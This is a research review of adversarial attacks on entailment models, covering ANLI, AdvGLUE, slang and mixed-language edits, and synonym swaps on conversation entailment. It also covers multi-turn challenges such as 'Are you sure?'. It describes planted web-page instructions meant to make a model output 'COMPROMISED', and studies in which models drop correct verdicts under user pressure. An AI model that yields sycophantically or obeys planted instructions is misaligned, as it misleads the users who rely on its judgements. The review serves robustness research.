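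The next table gives accuracy in percent on ANLI's test sets, with ordinary MNLI for comparison. Guessing would score 33%. XLNet is another pretrained model from the same period.

| Model | Trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
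| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

BERT scored 0% on round 1 because the test set contains only pairs that this same model got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got nearly half of them right. In the last two rows, RoBERTa beat XLNet on round 1 and on MNLI but lost to it on rounds 2 and 3, which workers had written to fool RoBERTa. Some of ANLI's difficulty is therefore specific to the models of 2019, so a later model would have an advantage even if it were no better at inference.

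ANLI measures accuracy on hard entailment pairs. It can't show how much accuracy a language model loses to an attack, because the pairs have no unattacked versions. The pairs have also been public since 2019, so a recent model's training data may include them and their labels.

A brief search found no ANLI scores for the frontier models of 2025 or 2026, although some may exist. The only recent claim it found is about much smaller models. Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *Token-Context Attention for NLI*, write that even language models with just under a billion parameters perform at chance on ANLI. This can't be true of every model that size, because the fine-tuned RoBERTa in the table, which has at most about 355 million parameters, averaged 53.7% over the three rounds.

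### Fixed sets made against older models

The usual fixed test set for language models is AdvGLUE, whose word edits all had to fool BERT and RoBERTa. DecodingTrust, a collection of trustworthiness tests, added AdvGLUE++, which the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a larger set of attacks aimed at newer language models. AdvGLUE++ should therefore be harder for them than AdvGLUE.

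The broadest recent use of both sets is aiXamine, a platform that runs safety and security tests on language models through their ordinary interfaces. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models and singled out GPT-4o as susceptible to adversarial attacks. They also write that "ChatGPT-4" ranked highly overall but struggled with adversarial prompts based on MNLI. This suggests a weakness in entailment in particular, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost.

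Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) extended the study to over 120 models, in a paper also called *aiXamine*. GPT-5 came first in their overall ranking, but that ranking covers nine kinds of test, including privacy, code security and refusals, so it is a poor measure of performance on entailment. Even their adversarial robustness score combines entailment with sentiment analysis and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. I found no separate entailment score for a current frontier model on either AdvGLUE or AdvGLUE++.

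Deniz and colleagues' most striking robustness result comes from distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Two models with the same base architecture scored 56.9 and 2.6 on adversarial robustness. The researchers attribute the lower score to training that used only the teacher's outputs and never corrected the student's own. They say this made the student's range of likely outputs too narrow, which left it brittle.

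But the distilled model more likely scored 2.6 because it rarely gave an answer that the scoring program could match to a label than because the attacks fooled it. Guessing would get about a third of three-label questions right and half of two-label ones. A test set can push a model well below chance if it is selected from that model's own errors, as ANLI's first round was with BERT, but AdvGLUE was not built around the distilled model. Failing to give a usable label would be a serious fault in a deployed system, but a different one from drawing the wrong inference when a word changes. The model's accuracy on the unattacked versions of the same questions would help to show which fault caused the low score.

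Three details of the platform also affect how to read any entailment score from it:

- The 2025 version uses 576 AdvGLUE prompts and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++. If the 576 are spread evenly over AdvGLUE's five tasks, each task has about 115, and an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Scores for individual attacks would rest on a dozen or so pairs each.
- The documentation for aiXamine describes its AdvGLUE MNLI test as sorting answers into "Entailment" and "No Entailment". A model that confuses contradiction with neutral would lose nothing. This suits a fact-checker who only needs to know whether the evidence supports a claim, but the resulting score isn't comparable with accuracy on three labels.
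- AdvGLUE++ is so large that checking it as AdvGLUE's developers checked their automatic edits, with five workers per example, would take about 190,000 judgements. A low score on it is hard to interpret without some check on how many of its edits changed the correct answer.

### Successive versions of the same model

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) found no steady gain in robustness from one version of GPT, Llama or Qwen to the next. Their tasks include the AdvGLUE versions of MNLI, QNLI and RTE, and they later extended the study to GPT-4o and Qwen 3.

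A prompt in their tests has up to three parts: the instructions, some solved examples, and the question itself. Liu and colleagues attacked each part separately and in combination. The attacked questions came from AdvGLUE. The attacked instructions came from PromptBench, a collection of altered prompts, and one of them simply has the string "5yWbBXztUY" at the end. They summarise each result as a performance drop rate:

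PDR = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

This measure has the same form as the attack success rate, but it also counts wrong answers that the edit happened to correct, so it can be negative. The next table shows how altered instructions affect four versions of GPT-4 on MNLI, with three solved examples in the prompt and the premise and hypothesis unaltered.

| GPT-4 version | Clean accuracy | With altered instructions | Drop rate |
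|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.1% | 87.7% | −0.7% |
| November 2023 | 83.7% | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| January 2024 | 85.9% | 85.0% | 1.0% |
| April 2024 | 68.5% | 65.2% | 4.8% |

Altering the instructions lowered the accuracy of the first three GPT-4 versions by at most one percentage point. Even without an attack, the April version was more than 17 points less accurate than the January version, so a company that relied on GPT-4 for entailment checks would have lost far more accuracy by upgrading than from the attack. The attack is also unlikely in practice, because someone spreading a false claim usually can't edit the checker's instructions.

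Newer versions of GPT-4o weren't consistently more accurate under attack either. On QNLI with altered instructions and no solved examples, the May 2024 version scored 88.9%, the August version 88.1% and the November version 83.0%. On MNLI, the November version tended to have the largest drop rates of the three.

Some errors came from the format of the answer. In tests without solved examples, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored worst on all five tasks, and Liu and colleagues found that it often did not follow the answer template. It got 18.9% of clean sentiment questions right, where guessing would get about half. Llama models had trouble with QNLI because their tokenizer splits the label "not_entailment" into five pieces, and they often seemed to capture the meaning without producing the exact label. The instruction-trained Llama 3 70B was usually the least accurate of its family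 on QNLI, but it had the smallest drop rate because its accuracy was already low.

Liu and colleagues also repeated their tests every week from early 2024. GPT-3.5's clean accuracy on MNLI and QNLI fell noticeably in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the default model to a newer version, and its accuracy under attack fell too. GPT-4 hardly changed over the same period. A robustness score for a commercial model should therefore include the model version and the test date.

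### Informal and mixed-language text

Edits that target no particular model allow a fairer comparison between classifiers and language models. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* makes this comparison on the same pairs before and after editing. The edits replace formal words with slang, replace nouns and verbs with emoji, and append a filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after all three edits are applied together.

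| Model | SNLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, fine-tuned | 89.1 → 75.9 | 81.5 → 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1 → 82.1 | 90.6 → 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.9 → 81.6 | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7 → 61.5 | 65.6 → 64.6 |

GPT-4o-mini lost less accuracy than either classifier, but it wasn't more accurate than RoBERTa after the edits. On SNLI, RoBERTa's five-point lead shrank to half a point, which isn't statistically significant. On MNLI, RoBERTa kept a lead of more than six points. These are average losses on unoptimised edits, so they don't measure how far a determined attacker could lower either score.

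Emoji alone lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI by 4.9 points, compared with 1.6 for fillers and 0.6 for slang. On MNLI, emoji lowered it by only 0.2 points. The smaller drop on MNLI more likely comes from the dataset than from the model, because emoji also lowered both classifiers' accuracy there by less than one point. The emoji list probably covers fewer of MNLI's words than of the people and actions in SNLI's captions. The paper instead suggests that GPT-4o-mini had seen more varied text in training, which would help with MNLI's range of genres.

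Some of the accuracy loss on SNLI may come from edits that change the correct label. The same emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy", so if a premise mentions a man and the hypothesis mentions a boy, the edit can replace both words with the same emoji. A model that then predicts entailment is correct about the edited text.

Translation changes the surface of a sentence much more. For *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) built premise and hypothesis pairs from templates with "all", "some" and "no", then machine-translated them from English into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili. They tested every combination of languages for premise and hypothesis, with 1,000 examples for each. The next table summarises accuracy over the 30 combinations that mix two languages, which is called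 code-switching. The averages are calculated from their results for each combination.

| Model | Average | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-9B | 51.2% | 41.3% | 67.0% |
| Phi-4 | 36.7% | 32.2% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.5% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.2% | 24.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-7B | 31.5% | 29.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.8% | 29.0% | 32.7% |

Guessing would score 33.3%, so most of these models had almost no accuracy to lose. Only Fanar-9B clearly did better than chance, so the evidence of a substantial loss comes from a single model. Its accuracy fell from 65% when both sentences were in English to an average of 50% when the premise stayed in English and the hypothesis was in another language.

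Gemma-7B did better on every mixed pair than on English alone, where it scored 17%. Always giving the same label would have scored 33%, so the 17% needs another explanation. Abdaljalil and colleagues count any answer they can't match to a label as wrong, and they list answer extraction and prompt wording among the possible reasons why switching languages sometimes seems to help. Their description of the method also mentions a low temperature, which makes a model's answers more consistent, but their list of settings gives 1.0, which leaves more to chance.

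The translations are also a problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues used a sentence encoder to compare each one with the English original, and the average similarity ranged from 0.81 for Arabic to 0.91 for French. Such scores can stay high when a small change reverses the meaning, as Chiang and Lee found with antonyms. In these templates, mistranslating a single "some" or "no" can change the correct label. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge this risk and present the benchmark as a way to find brittle behaviour, not as a measure of reasoning. They did not test any frontier models.

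### Does longer reasoning protect a model?

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how long it runs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning makes attacks fail. It used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without extra training against the attacks.

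In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give one of three answers: 42, one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer. In another set, the model looked up facts on a web page that contained planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". On many of these tasks, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

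Their tasks covered mathematics, harmful requests, rule following, web browsing and image classification, but not entailment. There is no known test of longer reasoning on attacked entailment pairs for later models either.

The browsing result might carry over to a premise with planted text such as "ignore the question and answer entailment", since the model again has to tell its task apart from someone else's instructions. When there is no instruction to ignore, as with a synonym swap, more reasoning would help only if the error came from a hasty reading. That may be the case with the logic templates or with "The doctor was paid by the actor", where working through the sentence step by step should give the right answer.

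Longer reasoning was least useful on tasks without a clear right answer. With harmful requests, attackers often found wording that made it debatable whether a reply broke the rules, and extra reasoning didn't reliably stop them. Entailment has a similar weakness, because annotators often disagree even on ordinary pairs. If an edit leaves the correct label open to dispute, a model could reason at length and still justify either answer.

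## What happens when the premise is a conversation?

In a conversation, the evidence for a hypothesis can be spread over several turns and two speakers, so a model has more ways to go wrong. Very few researchers have tested attacks on this task. The main evidence comes from one experiment in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense for Conversation Entailment Task* (2024), in which Yang, Krawec and Wu edited the hypotheses in Zhang and Chai's dataset. That dataset is small and many of its labels are debatable, which limits what the experiment can show.

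### A small dataset with disputed labels

Zhang and Chai had 15 volunteers read 50 transcripts from Switchboard, a collection of recorded two-person conversations on set topics. The volunteers picked out excerpts and wrote the 1,096 hypotheses, roughly half of them entailed. Four other people then judged each hypothesis.

All the annotators agreed on only 53% of the examples. Some of the disagreement came from the loose grammar of speech. One speaker says that Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, then "in India", then that many women are heads of state, and it isn't clear whether "in India" refers to Thatcher or to the other women. Annotators also differed over what a remark implied. When a speaker mentions that a friend had made buffalo chili, some inferred that the speaker ate it. Zhang and Chai kept the 875 examples on which at least 75% of the judgements agreed.

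They also required every hypothesis that isn't entailed to share most of its words with the excerpt, to keep volunteers from writing something irrelevant. The rule applied only to these hypotheses, although Yang and colleagues describe it as covering all of them. In one sample from sled-umich's *Conversation-Entailment*, the copy of the dataset that a University of Michigan lab distributes, speaker B asks whether A has seen the film *Sleeping with the Enemy*, and A says no. The hypothesis is that both speakers have seen it. Nearly all its words are in the dialogue, so a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly accept it.

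The dataset was very hard for early systems. Zhang and Chai's best 2010 system got 58.7% of 584 test examples right. It used information about who spoke each line and whether the line was, for example, a question or an opinion. Without that information, the best score was 53.9%. Zhang and Chai warned that the dataset's small size was a serious limitation for developing and testing systems.

### Correct verdicts without the right evidence

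Later models did better, but their correct answers often depended little on the relevant turns. Storks and Chai (2021) measured this in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* by giving a classifier parts of each dialogue as well as the whole. In one example, speaker A says that her leg is in a cast because she went back to an aerobics class. B says "Oh, no", and A adds that she ripped the ligaments in her ankle. The hypothesis is that she ripped them at the class. Only the full exchange entails this, because A mentions the class and the ligaments in separate turns.

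A dialogue of N turns has N(N + 1)/2 stretches of consecutive turns, including the whole dialogue, so this three-turn dialogue has six. Storks and Chai call a correct verdict coherent if the classifier also gives the right answer for every shorter stretch. "Strict coherence" is the share of all test examples with a correct and coherent verdict. "Lenient coherence" gives partial credit by averaging the accuracy on the stretches.

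Each model was fine-tuned on 703 examples. One version of RoBERTa was trained on MNLI before this fine-tuning. The last column is calculated from the reported figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Strict coherence | Lenient coherence | Correct verdicts that were coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55.8% | 28.5% | 35.7% | 51% |
| DeBERTa | 67.4% | 37.2% | 45.2% | 55% |
| RoBERTa | 70.9% | 39.0% | 47.5% | 55% |
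| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI first | 78.5% | 50.6% | 58.2% | 64% |

Almost half of RoBERTa's correct predictions were therefore incoherent. For example, it might have predicted entailment from one turn that didn't support the hypothesis, or predicted no entailment when given only the turns that did.

Strict coherence is hard to interpret on its own. If a whole dialogue doesn't entail a hypothesis, no part of it should either, so a classifier that always answered "not entailed" would be coherent on every such example. Storks and Chai report that the more common label makes up 57.8% of the data, which means this classifier would score at least 42%, more than RoBERTa. Short fragments of dialogue are also unlike the excerpts the models were trained on, which may have caused some of the errors.

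About 700 training examples may be too few for some models. BERT scored below 57.8%, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. In *Deeper dive into understanding the coherence of Conversation Entailment tasks*, a student project by Wang and Qin, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and XLNet also fell below that baseline, at 56.1% and 53.9%. An attack on any of these three models would mostly change answers that were correct by chance. RoBERTa scored clearly above the baseline and was the model attacked in the 2024 experiment.

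### Mild swaps helped the model and heavy ones hurt it

Yang and colleagues took the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large from Storks and Chai's study and replaced words in the hypotheses with words that have similar vectors. They list 703 examples for training, 110 for development and 172 for testing. The development examples are probably part of the training set, since the training and test sets alone add up to exactly the 875 examples that Zhang and Chai kept.

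Three settings control how heavy the edits are. Yang and colleagues varied them one at a time and measured accuracy on the test set. Raising the number of candidates per word above 100 made little difference, so they fixed it at 100. The table shows the two combinations of settings they discuss in most detail.

| Setting | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words to swap | 50% | 90% |
| Candidates per word | 100 | 100 |
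| Lowest similarity between a word and its replacement | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Effect on RoBERTa's accuracy | Rose slightly above 70% | Fell from 70% to 56% |

The mild edits raised accuracy because RoBERTa answered "entailed" too often, and the swaps mostly changed its answers to "not entailed". If six of ten such changes corrected mistakes, the model would gain six correct answers and lose four. Word overlap would explain both the excess of "entailed" answers and the effect of the swaps. Hypotheses that aren't entailed share most of their words with the dialogue by design, which may lead the model to label them "entailed", and swapping a word removes some of the overlap. Few words have a neighbour as close as 0.95, so most hypotheses probably changed very little, and the gain may have come from only a few examples.

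The strong edits also turned many correct "entailed" verdicts into "not entailed", and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues report accuracy under attack as 56% in their discussion but 58.7% in their results table. The difference is about five test examples and may come from two random runs of the same edits.

It isn't clear that RoBERTa's changed verdicts were errors. One of Zhang and Chai's dialogues entails that B was born in a certain county. If an edit replaced "born" with "raised", the dialogue would no longer support the hypothesis, but the scoring would still count "not entailed" as an error. A minimum similarity of 0.3, far below TextFooler's 0.7, could easily let such swaps through. They would mostly affect the entailed examples, because an unsupported hypothesis usually stays unsupported after a few random changes. Changes to the correct label would therefore produce the same pattern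 as a successful attack, with "entailed" verdicts turning into "not entailed".

Yang and colleagues read some of the edited sentences and found them unnatural even when they kept their meaning. They don't report how many sentences kept their label. They had planned to replace only adjectives and adverbs to protect the meaning, but the rules they list exclude only common function words and words already changed, so nouns and verbs could be replaced too.

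### The edits probably never consulted the model

The 2024 experiment most likely didn't query RoBERTa to choose its edits, as an attack like TextFooler would.

Its settings have the same names as those of a TextAttack tool for generating extra training data. TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes* includes a word-vector version of this tool with the same two rules about which words to leave alone and the same settings for candidates and similarity (50 and 0.8 by default). The code in TextAttack's *Augmenter Class*, which handles the share of words to swap, collects all the permitted substitutions, picks one at random and repeats until it has changed enough words. It has no input for a victim model. TextAttack describes the tool as a way to use its edits "outside of an attack".

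The results also suggest that the edits were random. An ordinary attack skips examples the model already gets wrong, so it can only lower accuracy, but the mild swaps raised it. Yang and colleagues mention a "greedy-candidate-search process", but they attribute fluctuations in accuracy to its randomness and don't describe using RoBERTa's answers to choose words.

If they used this tool, it would also explain why the share of words to swap had so little effect. For the nine-word hypothesis "B suggests A to watch Sleeping with the Enemy", the target is four swaps at 50% and eight at 90%. But without function words and the speakers' names, only "suggests", "watch", "Sleeping" and "Enemy" are left, so both settings would change the same four words.

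The 58.7% is therefore best read as accuracy on hypotheses that were edited heavily and at random. It can't be compared with the results of a search such as TextFooler's, which lowered BERT's accuracy much less when it chose its target words at random. A real search against the conversation model would probably lower its accuracy much further.

### A defence that adds noise

Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. If the defender knows the attack, they reasoned, the model can be trained on hypotheses edited in the same way. For an unknown attack, they proposed "embedding perturbation loss", which uses only the original training data and adds random noise during training:

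L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_N

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. L_N is the same loss after the noise is added, and α sets the balance between the two. In full, the two terms are:

L_CE = L(f(x), y)
L_N = L(f(x) + δ, y)

Here x is the final internal representation that RoBERTa computes, f(x) is the pair of scores the classifier gives to "entailed" and "not entailed", and y is the correct answer. The noise δ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

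Suppose the correct answer is "entailed" and the model scores it 2.0, against 0.5 for "not entailed". L_CE is about 0.20. If the noise lowers the first score by 0.8 and raises the second by 0.6, they become 1.2 and 1.1, and L_N is about 0.64. With α at 0.5, the total loss is about 0.42. The model can reduce it by moving the two scores further apart, so that noise of this size has less effect.

Yang and colleagues' explanation doesn't match this equation. They write that noise in the hidden outputs lets the model learn about nearby words, including synonyms. But the equation adds noise to the two final scores, after the model has processed the text, so no word's representation changes. To add noise to the hidden outputs, the second term would have to be L(f(x + δ), y). Even that would be a poor approximation of substituting a synonym, because x already combines information from the whole dialogue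 and hypothesis. Other methods add noise to the input word vectors, where a nearby point can correspond to a similar word.

### How much 172 examples can show

The next table gives the results on the 172 test examples before and after the strong edits, with the number of correct answers worked out from the percentages.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | After strong edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original data (Storks and Chai's model) | 70.9% (122) | 58.7% (101) |
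| Retrained | Original data, trained again | 73.8% (127) | 60.0% (103) |
| Fine-tuned | Baseline, then edited data | 67.4% (116) | 65.1% (112) |
| Augmented | Edited data only | 64.0% (110) | 59.3% (102) |
| Noise, α = 0.25 | Original data | 71.5% (123) | 57.0% (98) |
| Noise, α = 0.5 | Original data | 72.1% (124) | 61.0% (105) |
| Noise, α = 0.75 | Original data | 59.9% (103) | 51.2% (88) |

The noise models started from the same pretrained RoBERTa as the retrained model, so that is the fair comparison. With α at 0.5, noise raised accuracy on edited hypotheses from 60.0% to 61.0%, which is two examples. The 95% margin of error for a single accuracy p on n examples is:

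1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 172) ≈ 0.073

This is about seven percentage points either way. A paired test would be more sensitive because both models answered the same questions, but a net difference of two examples still couldn't be significant.

Yang and colleagues point out that the noise narrowed the gap between clean and edited accuracy. The gap fell from 24 examples to 19, but three of those five came from lower clean accuracy and only two from higher edited accuracy. Retraining the baseline also gained two examples on the edited hypotheses, and five on the clean ones. They take the small difference between the two baseline runs as a sign that training is stable, but it is at least as large as the improvement they credit to the noise.

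The choice of α further weakens the result. Yang and colleagues state that α was 0.5 in all their experiments, but their table compares three values, and they call 0.5 the best based on the test results. At 0.25 and 0.75, the model did worse on edited hypotheses than the one trained without noise. Even if the noise had no effect, the best of three attempts could easily be two examples ahead. In the abstract of the paper's second version, they write that the loss was introduced to "significantly bolster the model's robustness", which these numbers don't support.

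The evidence for training on edited data is stronger. The fine-tuned model got 11 more edited hypotheses right than the baseline it started from, but six fewer clean ones. In a paired test at the usual 5% level, the gain of 11 would be significant only if exactly one of the two models was right on no more than about 25 of the 172 examples. Two models with accuracies near 60% could well differ more often than that, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often these two did.

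The gain may also overstate the model's robustness. If some edits made entailed hypotheses unsupported but left their labels as "entailed", fine-tuning would have taught the model to accept unsupported statements. The test set contains the same kind of mislabelled examples, so this would look like robustness. It would also explain some of the loss on clean data, but so would forgetting the original task, as Yang and colleagues suggest. The model trained only on edited data did no better on edited hypotheses than the retrained one.

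The fall in the baseline's accuracy is the most reliable result. A net loss of 21 correct answers would be statistically significant even if the edits had changed whether the model was right on as many as 100 of the 172 examples. Heavy, random word replacement in the hypothesis therefore lowers the measured accuracy of a fine-tuned RoBERTa on this dataset. Without checking whether the edits changed the correct labels, nobody can say how much of the loss is due to model error.

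Ordinary training had already produced a larger improvement. Storks and Chai's RoBERTa got 135 of the 172 clean examples right when it was trained on MNLI first, 13 more than the version Yang and colleagues attacked. Yang's group didn't test the MNLI-trained model, so it isn't known whether the extra training would also have helped with edited hypotheses.

### Errors that are specific to dialogue

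Yang and colleagues' 2024 experiment did not change the dialogues. They had planned to add irrelevant or misleading sentences after the conversation, but they report no results from this. Their synonym swaps would work in much the same way with any premise, so the swaps reveal little about problems specific to dialogue, such as keeping track of who said what.

Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, give a better idea of what such problems look like, although they didn't run any attacks. Their system checks summaries of phone calls by extracting facts from a summary and testing whether the conversation entails each one. To choose an entailment model, they tested an MNLI-trained DeBERTa classifier on Zhang and Chai's data. It scored 77% to 79% on the selected excerpts, depending on the minimum entailment score they required to count a hypothesis as entailed.

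Most of the hypotheses the model wrongly accepted had the wrong speaker or the wrong tense. In one conversation, A says of someone else, "He, he plays on *Murphy Brown*", and the model accepted the hypothesis that A plays on the television series. This resembles the errors McCoy and colleagues found when they swapped subjects and objects, since the words match and only the person is wrong. An attacker could exploit this weakness by changing who did something, so that the model accepts a hypothesis that is no longer true. Synonym swaps are unlikely to expose it, because speakers' names have no synonyms and the swapping rules usually leave pronouns unchanged.

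Longer conversations made false statements easier to accept. When the premise was a whole conversation, Sung and colleagues split it into five-line chunks and counted a hypothesis as entailed if its score passed the threshold on any chunk. The table shows accuracy at the lowest and highest thresholds they tried.

| Threshold | Text given to the model | Entailed hypotheses | Hypotheses not entailed |
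|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Selected excerpt | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| 0.9 | Whole conversation | 92.2% | 39.7% |
| 0.98 | Selected excerpt | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.98 | Whole conversation | 85.0% | 61.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the model accepted about 60% of the unsupported hypotheses when it could search the whole conversation, compared with 36% when it had only the excerpt. A false statement passes if it resembles just one chunk, and a longer conversation has more chunks. Sung and colleagues chose 0.9 for the rest of their work because they cared more about recognising true statements. A system that must reject false claims would need a stricter threshold.

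Some of these errors may be faults in the dataset. Sung and colleagues found hypotheses labelled as entailed that the excerpt didn't support, although another part of the conversation did. This probably happened because Zhang and Chai's instructions were to judge whether a hypothesis followed from the excerpt given the whole history of the conversation. A model that sees only the excerpt can't always work out the intended answer. This may also explain some of the incoherent verdicts that Storks and Chai counted.

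The 2024 experiment has no known replication, either on a larger set of dialogues or with a prompted large language model. At an accuracy near 60%, a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 9,200 test examples. *CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022) contains enough material for this, with 53,105 inferences from 5,672 two-person dialogues. But its inferences concern causes, motives, emotional reactions and what is likely to happen next. Many are plausible without being entailed, so researchers would have to relabel them before using them to test an attack on entailment.

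## Can later turns talk a model out of a correct inference?

An attacker who can talk to a model can leave the premise and hypothesis unchanged, wait for the model's verdict, and then add turns that question it, contradict it or distract from it.

In one example dialogue, Ruth asks Omar whether his sister took the job in Leeds, and he says, "She did, and she starts on Monday." A user gives this dialogue to a chat model and asks whether it follows that Omar's sister took a job in Leeds. The model correctly says yes. The user can then ask "Are you sure?", or object that Omar never mentions a job. The objection is true, but Ruth mentions the job and Omar confirms that his sister took it, so the model should keep its verdict. The user could also ask how long the train to Leeds takes, then ask for the verdict again. The attack succeeds if the model changes its answer to no.

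Later turns leave the premise and hypothesis unchanged, so nobody has to check whether the correct label has changed, as they would after a synonym swap. This holds only if the later turns add no evidence. If the user adds that Omar's sister has since turned the job down, the correct answer is no longer clear.

The attack needs no search and only hard-label access, but the attacker must be able to reply to the model. A customer who disputes a chatbot's reading of a contract can reply, while someone whose post goes through an automated fact-checker usually can't. Fine-tuned classifiers aren't exposed because they label one pair and take no further turns.

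Nobody appears to have published such a test on SNLI or MNLI pairs, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Flips after "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment, in which a model answers a classification question, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the researchers compare the model's first and final answers. They ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

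Three of the tasks resemble entailment, because the model judges a statement or question against a given text or checks whether an argument is valid:

| Task | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this argument valid? (Logical Fallacy) | 33.0% | 37.4% | −4.9 |
| Is this summary consistent with its document? (SummEdits) | 48.1% | 50.7% | −15.7 |
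| Yes/no questions about a consumer contract (LegalBench) | 49.2% | 58.6% | −30.1 |

These include the smallest and the largest losses of all seven tasks, so the 17-point average is a poor guide to entailment. A formula from *Room to Reconsider* (2026) helps to explain the spread:

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Here Δ is the change in accuracy, a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of correct answers that it abandons. A challenge raises accuracy only if a is below c / (c + k). With two possible answers, changing a wrong one always corrects it, so the SummEdits figures give a break-even point of 0.507 / (0.507 + 0.481), or 51%. Any model clearly better than guessing will therefore lose accuracy. The models abandoned correct verdicts on summaries almost as often as wrong ones, so the challenge did little to distinguish correct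 verdicts from wrong ones.

The break-even points for the other two tasks are also just above 50%. By the same formula, the models' initial accuracy was roughly 60% on arguments and 82% on contracts. The models lost less on arguments partly because they had fewer correct answers to change.

The wording of the challenge made a large difference to accuracy. "Are you sure?" lowered it by 8.1 points across all tasks, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Saying that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by 22.8 points, and claiming a doctorate in linguistics lowered it by 17.9. Open disagreement therefore seems to reduce accuracy more than a claim of authority does.

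On SummEdits, eight of the ten models changed "consistent" to "inconsistent" more often than the reverse. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, with about 95% of its changes going from "inconsistent" to "consistent", the error that would help someone spread a false claim. It changed only 13% of its answers across all tasks, so the 95% figure probably rests on few conversations.

Laban and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on invented conversations in which the model should keep its answer half the time and correct it the other half. The best mixture of training data reduced the average drop in accuracy from 9.5 points to 3.8. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which they had kept out of the training data, the drop shrank from 26.5 points to 12.9. Training on a single task made the model worse. A model that never changed its answers would lose no accuracy on this test, but it would also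 never correct a mistake.

### Longer replies and newer models

The models in the FlipFlop experiment replied briefly, with a median of 36 words after the challenge. *Room to Reconsider* tested small open models and found that accuracy mostly held up or improved when they could write full replies. The only estimated loss was 1.2 points, for OLMo-2 7B on school science questions, and its margin of error includes zero. The challenge helped Qwen3-4B on the same questions because its initial accuracy, 85.9%, was below the 93.2% at which gains and losses would cancel out.

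*Not One Belief* (2026) found no such benefit for short factual answers. Challenges that offered no alternative answer made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. The results probably differ because a model can work through a science question again but can't work out a fact it never learned. Entailment should be closer to the science questions, since the model can reread the premise.

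Huang and Zhang (2026) provide the broadest evidence on frontier models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They tested eleven models on moral judgements and arithmetic, then repeated each conversation without the user's challenge and subtracted the answer changes that happened anyway. The FlipFlop experiment had no such control, so some of the flips it recorded may have happened without a challenge.

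On the moral judgements, a model's resistance to one kind of pressure barely predicted its resistance to another. GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts rose by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 and 21.7 points respectively. Claude Opus 5's verdicts didn't measurably change under either kind of pressure. In the other models, pressure had much more effect on questions where the model's own answers varied from one attempt to the next. If entailment works the same way, verdicts on borderline pairs will be the easiest to overturn.

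Turns that only distract seem to do less damage. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on coding, databases, actions and mathematics, with the instructions spread over several turns. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points when a clarification that didn't change the task was added, and by 8.1 points when the user considered a change to the task and then rejected it.

### Eight rounds of pressure

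An attacker can also express a wrong opinion over several rounds. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested this on three models, using questions they had shown they could answer. In all three, several rounds overturned more answers than a single round did.

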